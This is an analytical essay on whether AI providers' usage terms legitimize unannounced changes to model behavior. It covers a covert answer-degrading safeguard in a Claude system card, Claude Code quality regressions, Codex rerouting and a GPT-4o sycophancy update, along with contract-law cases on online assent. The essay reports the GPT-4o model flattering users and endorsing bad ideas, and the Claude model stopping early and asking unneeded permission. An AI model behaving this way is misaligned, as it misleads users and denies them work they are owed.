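# Whether Disclosure in Usage Policies Makes Hidden Changes to AI Behavior Legitimate

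## The question and the argument that disclosure is enough

Most users of large AI models reach them through a website, an app or a programming tool, which sends their text to a company's computers and returns an answer. That company, the provider (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude), can change how the model responds at any time, for everyone or for a few people, and users have no earlier copy to compare it with. Providers state in their published terms that the service may change. The question is whether that statement makes a later, unannounced change legitimate.

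In early January 2026, ChatGPT subscribers could choose a model named GPT-5.2 Thinking, which works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of the model's settings, Standard and Light, after observing that users preferred faster replies. It also reduced a third setting, Extended, by mistake. The model's name stayed the same. The first entry about these changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) is dated February 4, twenty-five days later. That day, OpenAI restored Extended and also recorded another small cut to Standard, made the day before. But OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, already contained this sentence: "We may update these Terms or our Services accordingly from time to time."

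A subscriber who noticed weaker answers in mid-January might have complained that nobody had told them about the change, and OpenAI could have replied that it had. The dispute is about hidden changes, which are changes in how an AI service responds that the affected user does not hear about at the time. The cut in thinking time was a hidden change for any subscriber whom OpenAI did not reach in some other way.

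### How a model changes while its name stays the same

The name in the menu is a label for several separate things. The most basic is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Providers save versions of the weights as "snapshots" and can put a new snapshot behind an old name. OpenAI did this with its model o4-mini in June 2025, then withdrew the new snapshot within a week because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

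Developers, who connect their own software to a model through a programming interface (an API), can choose a name that is meant to point to different versions of a model over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has entries for snapshots behind the name "chat-latest" on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, with a warning that more will follow. Developers who choose that name can therefore know that the model will change. The name "GPT-5.5 Instant" gives no such hint, but OpenAI also changed the style of that model's answers on May 28.

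A provider can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of every conversation. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the problem did not affect its API. So two customers using Claude Opus 4.7 during those days, one in Claude Code and one through the API, could get different behavior from the same model.

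Reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate work a model does before it answers, is another such setting, and the one OpenAI lowered in January. Anthropic also lowered the default in Claude Code, from high to medium, on March 4 because long waits were making the program look frozen. It explained the change in a dialog box inside the product, so the change was not hidden. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7 because enough users complained that the tool felt less intelligent.

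Providers can also use routing, in which a classifier, a program that sorts incoming requests, sends some of them to another model. Routing is called fallback when the provider answers with a different and usually less capable model than the one the user chose. Not all routing is to a less capable model. In 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and it said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. After launching its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some users whose requests tripped its cybersecurity checks. According to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was still only planning on-screen notifications at that point.

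The least visible method is steering. While a model computes an answer, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, and engineers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a topic or a tendency. Adding or subtracting that direction shifts the answer without changing the weights or the prompt. Anthropic listed steering among the methods it would use on certain requests to Claude Fable 5 without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) records that Anthropic dropped the plan after an outcry from researchers.

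Some hidden changes are accidents, such as the cut to OpenAI's Extended setting and a bug that Anthropic introduced into Claude Code on March 26. The bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of a session instead of only once, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A company cannot announce a change it does not know it has made, so the argument about advance disclosure applies mainly to deliberate changes. For accidents, the question is how soon the company tells people once it knows.

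### Where a provider might have disclosed the change

Four kinds of document matter, and providers write them for different readers.

The terms of service are the standard contract between provider and user. OpenAI and Anthropic each have separate terms for individuals in much of Europe, individuals elsewhere, and businesses and developers.

A usage policy sets out what users may not do with the service. Anthropic's consumer terms make its *Usage Policy* part of the contract, and the policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use another company's product that includes Claude. Because the policy is about users' conduct, someone who wants to know what the provider might do to the answers has to find a sentence or two in a long list of prohibitions.

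System cards are technical reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and Anthropic publishes one with each major release. Their most likely readers are researchers and journalists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and users don't have to accept it.

Release notes are dated entries about particular changes. OpenAI keeps one set in its help center for ChatGPT users and another for developers. Release notes tend to be the most specific of the four, but in the January case the entry appeared weeks after the change.

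Anthropic also says it will send an email when it updates certain documents, including its commercial terms and usage policy but not its consumer terms. These emails cover changes to the text, but a model's behavior can change without any change to the documents.

### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that disclosure is enough runs as follows:

1. The provider published a statement that it may change or restrict the service's behavior.
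2. By accepting the terms, the user agreed to that statement.
3. Agreement to change in general covers each later change, including unannounced ones.
4. A change the user has agreed to in this way is legitimate.

It follows that a hidden change is legitimate whenever the provider has published such a statement and the user has accepted the terms.

There are good reasons to think that disclosure in a usage policy is enough. A provider cannot list next year's changes in this year's contract, and it has good reasons to keep making changes. OpenAI's stated reasons include new legal requirements, security and safety. Many changes are small and welcome. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and hardly anyone would have felt wronged if it had done so unannounced. If providers had to announce every change, people would soon stop reading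 the announcements. Users who dislike the arrangement can also cancel.

The first premise is the easiest to check, and some version of it is true for the large providers. The United States version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) includes the line "Our Services are novel and will change." In the same section, the company reserves a right to modify the services "at any time without notice to you". General clauses like these establish that the service may change, but not what will change, when, or for whom. With specific advance notice, users would know before a change what will be different and who will be affected.

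The exact wording of a disclosure also matters. Anthropic's current usage policy describes "real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs". In an earlier version, preserved in a third-party record, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the company reserved the power to "block or modify model outputs". People notice a missing answer but may well not notice a modified one. The earlier wording therefore gave the company more grounds for hidden changes, but only when inputs violated the policy.

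The second premise is that the user agreed to the statement. Both companies treat use of the service as agreement to their terms, and the law has its own test for when an outward act such as a click counts as assent. But that agreement covers only statements that are part of the contract. Anthropic's terms limit the agreement to the terms themselves and any other terms they expressly incorporate, and a system card is not a set of terms. A provider that discloses a practice only in a system card therefore satisfies the first premise but not the second. The second premise also fails for someone who uses Claude through another company's product and has never accepted Anthropic's terms, unless they agreed to the statement through that company's own terms.

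The argument depends most on its third premise. Anthropic's American terms support it fairly directly, since they mention modification and the absence of notice in one sentence. OpenAI's terms support it less. They promise at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact" the user, but make no matching promise about changes to the service. One can infer from that silence that OpenAI may change the service unannounced, but the user never saw this written down. The wording alone may also not settle which changes the user has accepted. Agreeing that a service may change does not obviously include agreeing to hidden changes, just as a diner who accepts that a restaurant's menu may change has not obviously agreed to be served a different dish under the name of the one they ordered.

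The fourth premise looks like the harmless one. Whether it is true depends on what "legitimate" means.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

A change may be legitimate in three senses. It is valid under the contract if the provider stayed within the agreement and the law will enforce that agreement. It is not deceptive if nothing the provider said, showed or left out gave users a false belief on a material point, one likely to affect their decision to buy, use or rely on the service. It is morally justified if there are good enough reasons for it and the people it affects are treated fairly.

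Suppose a provider sends part of its evening traffic to a smaller, cheaper model while the screen still shows the name of the larger model each subscriber picked. The provider's terms allow modification without notice. If a court enforces that clause as written, the change is valid under the contract. It is also very likely deceptive, because subscribers rely on the false name on the screen. Now suppose the provider adds a line under each affected answer naming the model that wrote it. Giving notice at that point removes the deception, but it does not settle whether the change is fair to a subscriber who paid in advance for a year of the larger model.

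In the contract sense, the fourth premise is close to a truism, because a change the user validly agreed to is within the agreement. In the moral sense, it is a substantial claim that needs an argument about what a person's consent can authorize when they do not know what they are consenting to. The danger is establishing the conclusion in the contract sense and then relying on it in another. Showing that the terms permit a change answers a charge of breach of contract, but not a user's complaint of having been misled.

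Good reasons for a restriction are not enough to justify hiding it either. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" for keeping others from building frontier models with its product, but calls the plan to do this without telling users "a serious mistake".

### Consumers and business customers

The contract sense also gives different results for different customers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Anthropic promises these consumers at least 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that would materially limit or reduce the service's features, availability or functionality. It refunds fees for the unused period to subscribers who leave over a material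 change. It also acknowledges a legal duty to supply services that conform to the terms, and the contract cannot take away consumers' statutory rights. The American version, with the same effective date, has the clause on modification without notice and states that Anthropic will not be liable for any change. The same hidden change could therefore be a breach for a consumer in Ireland but permissible, on the face of the contract, for one in the United States.

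Most consumer statutes do not protect businesses, which depend instead on their contracts. Those contracts can promise more than an American consumer gets. In its services agreement for business customers, OpenAI promises to email the account holder if an update "materially reduces" the functionality of the services. Its terms for individuals contain no equivalent, so a freelancer who does client work on a personal ChatGPT subscription is not promised an email, even though the work is commercial.

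## What providers changed and what they had disclosed

A general clause in the terms is enough to make the first premise true, but users learn very little from it. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test, because we can compare what the company did with what it had already published. Anthropic wrote in a system card that it would covertly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers. It also lowered a default setting in Claude Code and explained the change in a dialog box that some users never noticed. OpenAI sent some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to an older model before its on-screen notices were ready. It also released a GPT-4o update that unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter users.

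### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new restrictions on four subjects. For cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), it used visible fallback, meaning that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that a classifier flagged, and the user saw a notice. The fourth subject was frontier model development, or building the most advanced language models. Willison preserves the original system card passage, where Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". The user would instead get an answer from Fable 5 that Anthropic had made worse.

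Anthropic named three methods as examples: steering, prompt modification and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. With prompt modification, the company changes the text that reaches the model, so the model may be following instructions that the user never wrote. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts the model by training a small set of weights, which takes much less computation than retraining all of it. With any of these methods, the user still sees the same model name. In that passage Anthropic did not explain how much worse the answers would be, or in what way. A weakened answer might be code that runs slowly, or advice that leaves out the best option.

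The targets included requests about pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of a model's training), training spread over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those few organizations could still be heavy, even though the overall average is low.

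The longer extract in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* includes Anthropic's reasons for restricting the answers but none for hiding the restriction. The company was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without matching safeguards. It added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule.

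Anthropic disclosed all this in the system card. In its much shorter launch post, it said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but covered only the three kinds of visible fallback and a new rule on keeping customers' data. It also promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8, which was accurate because the hidden safeguards involved no fallback. But someone who read only the launch post would probably have concluded that Anthropic told users whenever a restriction affected them.

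People found out about the policy by reading the card, not by noticing bad answers. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage, and Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours of the release. Disclosure worked in the sense that the public learned of the policy almost at once, but nobody outside the company could learn whether it had affected their own requests.

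Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. A visible notice would not have answered that complaint. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who wrote the Interconnects commentary, objected largely to Anthropic hiding the restriction. He found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them, and he asked why the company had no classifier that would openly downgrade AI research requests.

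On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company finally explained why it had hidden them. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests. It also said that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimize their own chips, a national-security reason that was not in the original passage. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

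On June 11, Anthropic revised the card. In the company's apps, a request that triggers the classifier now falls back to an Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. The company recorded the revision in a changelog at the front of the card and kept a short section about the original safeguards, which "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The only detail in that section about the practical effect of the weakening is that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. Neither the changelog nor the section mentions that users could not see the original safeguards. The original wording is now available only in copies people made before the revision.

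Some press reports confused the two kinds of safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that for a researcher building an AI system, the program "would default to a less capable model". Anthropic had ruled that out in the original card. The difference matters because Opus 4.8 has published test results, so someone who knows it wrote an answer can judge how far to rely on it. The weakened Fable 5 had no name of its own, so nobody could look up its test results.

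On the first premise, Anthropic did better than most. On the day of the release, it published the subject of the restriction, some of the methods and an estimate of the scale. That gave specific advance notice to anyone who read the card before using the model. But in the same passage, Anthropic ruled out notifying users at the time a restriction or substitution was applied to their requests. A researcher who had read the whole card and then got poor code from Fable 5 could not tell whether the cause was the safeguard, an ordinary error or a badly worded question.

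### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three changes to Claude Code led to about six weeks of complaints: the lower default for reasoning effort, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and the system-prompt line that shortened responses. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on. This variation made the cause hard for both users and Anthropic to find.

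Anthropic did more to announce the lower effort setting than many of its critics acknowledged. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that the dialog box about the change had let users opt out. The company had also displayed the effort level the first few times people opened the program afterwards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that a company spokesperson also pointed to an entry in the changelog.

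Some users missed all of this. One replied to Cherny that they had not known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day to it. Even users who knew about the default could not always change it. Nolan reports that Pro subscribers had no way to do so in Claude's desktop version or in Cowork, a related Anthropic product.

Anthropic's admissions are fairly narrow. It acknowledges that its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits at medium effort, and that making medium effort the default was a mistake. It also admits the bug and the harm from the line added to the system prompt. But it says that "We never intentionally degrade our models." This is true of the weights, which did not change, but less obviously true of the product, since the company knowingly chose a default that it had measured as slightly worse. Anthropic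 would presumably say it traded some quality for speed, and Claude Code users could still select high effort.

Many users suspected something larger. Their main evidence was a log analysis that Nolan cautiously attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, noting that Claude produced it from benvanik's own data. It covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. Over that period, the number of files the model read per edit fell from 6.6 to about 2. The model also became more likely to stop early or ask for unnecessary permission.

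Those counts came straight from the logs, but the analysis's figures for how much the model was thinking are estimates. Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning from users in early March, so the later logs contained a coded signature for each block of reasoning but not the reasoning itself. In 7,146 earlier blocks where both were available, the size of the signature was closely correlated with the length of the reasoning (0.971), so the signatures could be used to estimate length. By this estimate, the typical length of the reasoning was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February and 600 after the middle of March.

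If those estimates are right, most of the decline came before March 4, so the lower default effort cannot have caused it. Cherny offered another explanation, that Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default when it launched Opus 4.6 on February 9, letting the model decide how long to think. The timing fits, because the analysis uses the days up to February 8 as its baseline. Cherny therefore accepted that deliberate changes had affected how much the model thought, but he rejected the claim that hiding the reasoning had reduced it, saying that hiding it changed only the display.

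A Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the report made the most serious accusation, that Anthropic limited how much its models reasoned according to the load on its computers and hid the reasoning so that nobody would notice. The evidence for this is weak. If Anthropic were saving computing power at busy times, reasoning should be shorter during working hours, but the analysis found that after March 8 it was longer then than at other times. The highest hourly figure, for 1 a.m., is based on only 13 blocks. Anthropic has denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand.

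The data are also limited to one very heavy user, who in early March went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Some of the decline may reflect that change, and the March 26 bug may have contributed to the worst days at the end of the period. The logs do establish that this user's results became much worse and that the lower default effort was not the whole reason. A Microsoft researcher quoted by Nolan had set effort to the maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy".

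At first, Anthropic's Cherny defended the new default and proposed to test high effort for business customers. As complaints continued, the company restored high effort in April, then set an even higher default for its newest model, Opus 4.7. After fixing the other two problems, it reset all subscribers' usage limits. It promised to test every change to the system prompt more broadly and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence, but it did not promise to announce each system prompt change. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

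The three changes therefore differ under the first premise. Claude Code users got notice of the lower effort setting when it took effect, although the notice did not reach everyone. Anthropic's report mentions no such notice about the line in the system prompt, and a user who had read only the terms would have known only that the company reserved a general right to make changes. Anthropic could not have announced the bug in advance, so its duty was to investigate the complaints and report what it found, which took until late April.

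### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore ran automated checks that led it to reroute some users' requests to GPT-5.2, an older model.

On launch day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations" while the company was still calibrating them. Security engineers could learn from this sentence that they might be affected, but not how, since "impacted" could equally mean a refusal, a delay, a suspended account or an answer from another model.

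On-screen notices were still only planned, so users who suspected something had to investigate for themselves. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide from late April, describes one way to do this: run a trivial test command and read the model's name in the program's structured output. This takes a programmer a minute, but it does little to help users who have no reason to look.

Many of the people affected probably had no reason to look. A bug apparently caused OpenAI to flag some users whose work was harmless. Someone trying to break into a bank's computers might expect the provider to respond, but an engineer fixing a login page would more likely conclude that the new model was overrated. Notice at the time matters most to people whom a classifier flagged by mistake, because they are the ones who would want to correct the mistake.

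OpenAI did offer ways to correct mistakes. Vaughan tells users to report them through a feedback command, and describes a program in which individuals could verify their identity to get fuller access. OpenAI has since added a section to its developer documentation on what it does when suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes set thresholds. The section is closer to specific advance notice than the launch-day warning was.

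Rerouting also differs from the original Fable 5 safeguards in the evidence it leaves. When a different model writes the answer, OpenAI's software could display that model's name. But a truthful label would still show the name of the model the user chose if a company had steered or retuned it.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

The GPT-4o case is different because OpenAI did not intend the change that users complained about. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

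OpenAI had published a release note that day. It mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that would make the model more proactive. The note was timely and fairly specific, but it did not describe what users were about to experience, because OpenAI did not know. Users found out by talking to the model, and soon posted many screenshots of its absurd praise on social media. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

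In an account published on May 2, OpenAI put much of the blame on a change in training. It had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and this had weakened other signals that were keeping flattery in check. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

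Advance disclosure could not have prevented the flattery, and few people would say the flattery was legitimate because the terms gave OpenAI a general right to update its services. OpenAI itself treated it as a fault to be explained and fixed. The terms permitted the intended update, but users can hardly have agreed to a defect that even the provider had not noticed.

The case also led OpenAI to promise to tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and to list known limitations. Eight months later it cut GPT-5.2's thinking time and left the change out of its release notes for weeks. Whether a thinking-time setting counts as a model update is debatable, but the distinction doesn't matter to a subscriber who gets a shallower answer.

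### What kinds of statement the companies had made

The large providers mostly use general reservations in their standard contracts, such as the lines already quoted from OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's American terms. These clauses permit changes without specifying them.

Some providers also promise in their contracts to give notice of changes. In the general terms of service that took effect in May 2024, Google states that it sometimes adds or removes features and raises or lowers limits. It also promises reasonable advance notice of material changes that harm a person's use of a service, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse. Anthropic's promise of notice to European consumers is comparable.

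A promise to give notice of material changes is more useful to users than a bare reservation of the right to make changes, but it doesn't tell them about any particular change. Its value depends on whether the company, which is the first to judge, decides that a change is material. The exceptions can also be wide. A provider could plausibly describe a safeguard like the original one in Fable 5 as a measure to prevent abuse, and under Google's wording it might then not have to give advance notice.

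The table sorts the main statements by what a user could learn from them.

| What the company stated or did | Where | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may update its services from time to time | Terms of use | General reservation |
| Anthropic may modify its services without notice | Consumer terms, American version | General reservation |
| Anthropic may block or limit certain outputs | Usage policy | General reservation |
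| Google will give reasonable notice of harmful material changes, with exceptions | General terms of service | General reservation, with a promise of advance notice |
| Anthropic will give 30 days' notice of material reductions, where feasible | Consumer terms, European version | Promise of specific advance notice |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks may affect people doing security work | Launch-day announcement | Specific about who, vague about what |
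| Anthropic will covertly weaken answers on frontier model development | Original Fable 5 system card | Specific advance notice that rules out notice at the time |
| Anthropic will send flagged requests to an Opus model and tell the user | Revised Fable 5 system card | Specific advance notice, with a promise of notice at the time |
| Anthropic explained the lower default effort in a dialog box | Inside Claude Code | Notice at the time |

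The contracts that users accept contain the vague statements and the promises that depend on a later judgment. The specific statements are in system cards, announcements and dialog boxes, which are not part of the contract. This is a difficulty for the argument that disclosure is enough, because that argument requires a single statement that is informative enough to disclose the change and that the user has agreed to.

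A provider could fix this by moving the specific statement into the contract. Anthropic, for example, could have put its passage about hidden safeguards in the consumer terms. Nothing in the four cases shows that this would be impossible, but the contract would need frequent revision, and OpenAI, for one, promises users 30 days' notice when a revision materially harms them. Even with the passage in the contract, users might not have meaningfully agreed to it.

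### Why a ban on users is not a disclosure about the provider

Anthropic justified the hidden safeguards partly by citing its terms, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models. The company presented the safeguards as a way of enforcing that ban, and it has described such rules as standard across the industry. One might conclude that users who had accepted the ban already knew what to expect.

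But the ban is about what users may do, and they can infer from it only the ordinary consequences of breaking it, such as a refused request, a warning or a closed account. Users can see each of these happen, and can protest if they think the provider has made a mistake. They would not expect the provider to secretly weaken its output. Suppose a tool-hire shop forbids customers to use its drills on concrete. A customer who ignored the rule might expect to lose the deposit, but not that the shop would guess their plans and hand them a drill with the power secretly turned down.

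The safeguard also affected people the ban did not cover. The ban applies to those who build competing models, while the safeguard applied to requests that Anthropic's systems classified as frontier model development, including work on distributed training and chip design. A university engineer who studies how to train models across many machines may not be competing with anyone. That engineer could read the terms carefully, correctly conclude that the ban did not apply, and still receive a weakened answer. Anthropic expected very few errors of this kind, and it may have been right, but the ban did not warn the people affected by them.

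The closest thing to a warning in the contract is the usage policy's line that safeguards may "block or limit certain outputs". A lawyer might argue that this covers the interventions that Anthropic described in the system card, which "limit Claude's effectiveness". But next to "block", "limit" most naturally suggests leaving something out, such as a dangerous step in a set of instructions, rather than making the whole answer worse. Even the policy's earlier wording about modified outputs would not have covered the university engineer, whose inputs did not violate the policy.

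To disclose the practice, a company would have to describe its own conduct by saying that it may secretly give worse answers to users it thinks are building a frontier model. Anthropic wrote something close to that in the system card. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* lists the company's existing bans on distillation and on building competing products, then describes the hidden safeguard as "something else". Many researchers evidently agreed. The bans already applied to them, and if they had understood those bans to include covertly weakened answers, the passage in the card would not have been news.

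## Whether clicking "I agree" is agreement to the terms

Under American contract law, someone who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has usually agreed to them. Courts apply the objective theory of assent, which means they ask how a reasonable person on the other side would have understood the click and mostly ignore what the user privately thought. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a Virginia case from 1954, a couple signed a note on a restaurant bill agreeing to sell their farm for $50,000, then insisted it had been a joke over drinks. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take the note seriously.

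The theory protects people who rely on what others say and do, since they cannot see anyone's private doubts. It also leads to what lawyers call the duty to read, under which a person who signals acceptance cannot escape a term later by saying they never read it. The name is a little misleading, because nobody can sue a user for not reading. Very few people read terms, but that alone does not undo their assent.

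Users do need a fair chance to notice that there is a contract. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, stated this limit in an influential decision, *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The court quoted the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Restatement's rule, conduct counts as assent only if the person intends the conduct and "knows or has reason to know" that the other side may infer agreement from it. Someone can press "Continue" deliberately with no reason to think they are accepting a contract.

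### What courts require of each kind of screen

The online cases grew out of disputes about boxed software. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced terms that the buyer could read in full only after paying. Matthew Zeidenberg had bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM at the consumer price. The box mentioned a license, which allowed only noncommercial use. The full text was inside the box and appeared on the screen when the program ran. Zeidenberg sold access to the listings online. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that the license bound Zeidenberg because he could have read it and returned the product for a refund, but used the product instead.

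In Specht v. Netscape (2002), by contrast, the federal appeals court in New York held that users had not agreed to license terms they had no reason to look for. The users had clicked a button to download a free program, and Netscape mentioned the terms only further down the page, where users did not need to scroll. They later alleged that the program was secretly reporting their downloads to Netscape. Because they had not agreed to the license, Netscape could not use it to move the dispute out of court.

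Courts now sort online contracts by what the user has to do. With "clickwrap", the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. With "browsewrap", the company puts a link to its terms on the page, often in the footer, and treats continued use of the site as acceptance. Courts rarely enforce browsewrap unless the user actually knew about the terms. According to *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, most websites use browsewrap anyway because companies do not want to add friction to their sites.

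Most of the difficult cases are about "sign-in wrap", which falls between these two. The user presses a button that has some other purpose, such as "Sign up", and a line of text nearby states that pressing it means accepting the linked terms. In *Berman*, the Ninth Circuit held that a user who did not actually know of the terms is bound only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something that unambiguously showed assent.

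The websites in *Berman*, which offered gift cards and free samples, met neither requirement. One visitor had pressed a large green button to confirm her zip code. A sentence above the button began "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", but it was in tiny, barely legible gray type and did not explain that pressing the button would count as agreeing.

The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025) applied the same test more strictly. Katherine Chabolla bought a gym subscription through three screens, each with a link to the terms. On the first, the notice was below a Facebook sign-up button that she had no reason to use. The second had a notice that "signing up" meant agreeing, but its button was labeled "Continue". The third had the words "I agree" above a button labeled "Redeem now". Two of the three judges held that she had not agreed to the terms. Judge Jay Bybee,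 dissenting, thought three notices and three clicks were enough.

Two months later, the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) that a site must explain which act will count as assent, and that even a strong hint is not enough. Judge Ryan Nelson followed precedent in the court's opinion but argued in a separate concurrence that the precedent was mistaken, so the rule may change.

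### The 2026 cases, including one about an AI chatbot

In August 2026, a federal judge in California applied these decisions to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Austin Skaggs had sued over alleged disclosure of private information, and xAI tried to use a clause in its terms to move the case to Texas. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page, which had four sign-up buttons, then a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and then a gray notice about the terms. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop at the line for existing customers. The chat screen also had a notice saying that messaging Grok meant agreeing to the terms, but it was at the bottom of the page, far from the box where users type.

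The judge accepted that Skaggs should have expected some terms to apply, since he had chosen to open an account and had repeatedly used Grok for sensitive matters. But expecting terms was not a substitute for being shown them, so xAI could not hold him to either version.

In the argument that disclosure is enough, the second premise is false for a user in this position. If xAI silently changed Grok's behavior, it could not justify the change to this user by citing a clause in those terms. The user might still lose a claim for breach of contract, because without a contract xAI may never have promised a free user any particular service. Someone who pays for a named model has a stronger position, because the purchase itself is a contract even if the fine print is not part of it. What the provider owes would then depend on ordinary contract law.

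Courts elsewhere have been less consistent. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC*, the Sixth Circuit, also applying California law, held a man to terms linked just below a button marked "Calculate" on a site that refers people to mortgage lenders. The court called it a close question whether the link was conspicuous, according to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), another law firm's review. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, applying Florida law, did not hold a video service subscriber to terms linked in gray beneath two large red subscription buttons. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, finding the link hard to miss.

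ClassPass won a similar case in April 2026, *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, when a judge in the Northern District of California sent a subscriber's claims to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. One difference from *Chabolla* was that a screen had the heading "Sign up". In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) complains that outcomes now depend on tiny differences and that the judge cited no evidence of what consumers think. His criticism is fair, because the whole test depends on what a reasonable user would notice, which researchers could measure.

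AI providers can avoid most of this uncertainty by adding a checkbox. Proskauer also reviews Hoover v. Cleo AI, a May 2026 case about a financial app. The court refused to hold users to terms presented through a 2019 screen with a "Continue" button, but it held two of them to terms displayed on a 2025 screen that explained what pressing "I agree" would mean. Poor page design therefore gives particular users a defense, but it is a weak objection to the second premise in general.

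Nearly all these disputes are about arbitration or where a case will be heard, but the test applies to the whole document. The notices in *Berman* mentioned arbitration by name. The Ninth Circuit gave this no weight because the question was whether the users had agreed to any of the terms. By the same reasoning, a user who ticks a proper box on a well-designed page accepts the whole document, including a sentence about changes to the service that the sign-up page never mentioned.

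### Terms that a valid click may not cover

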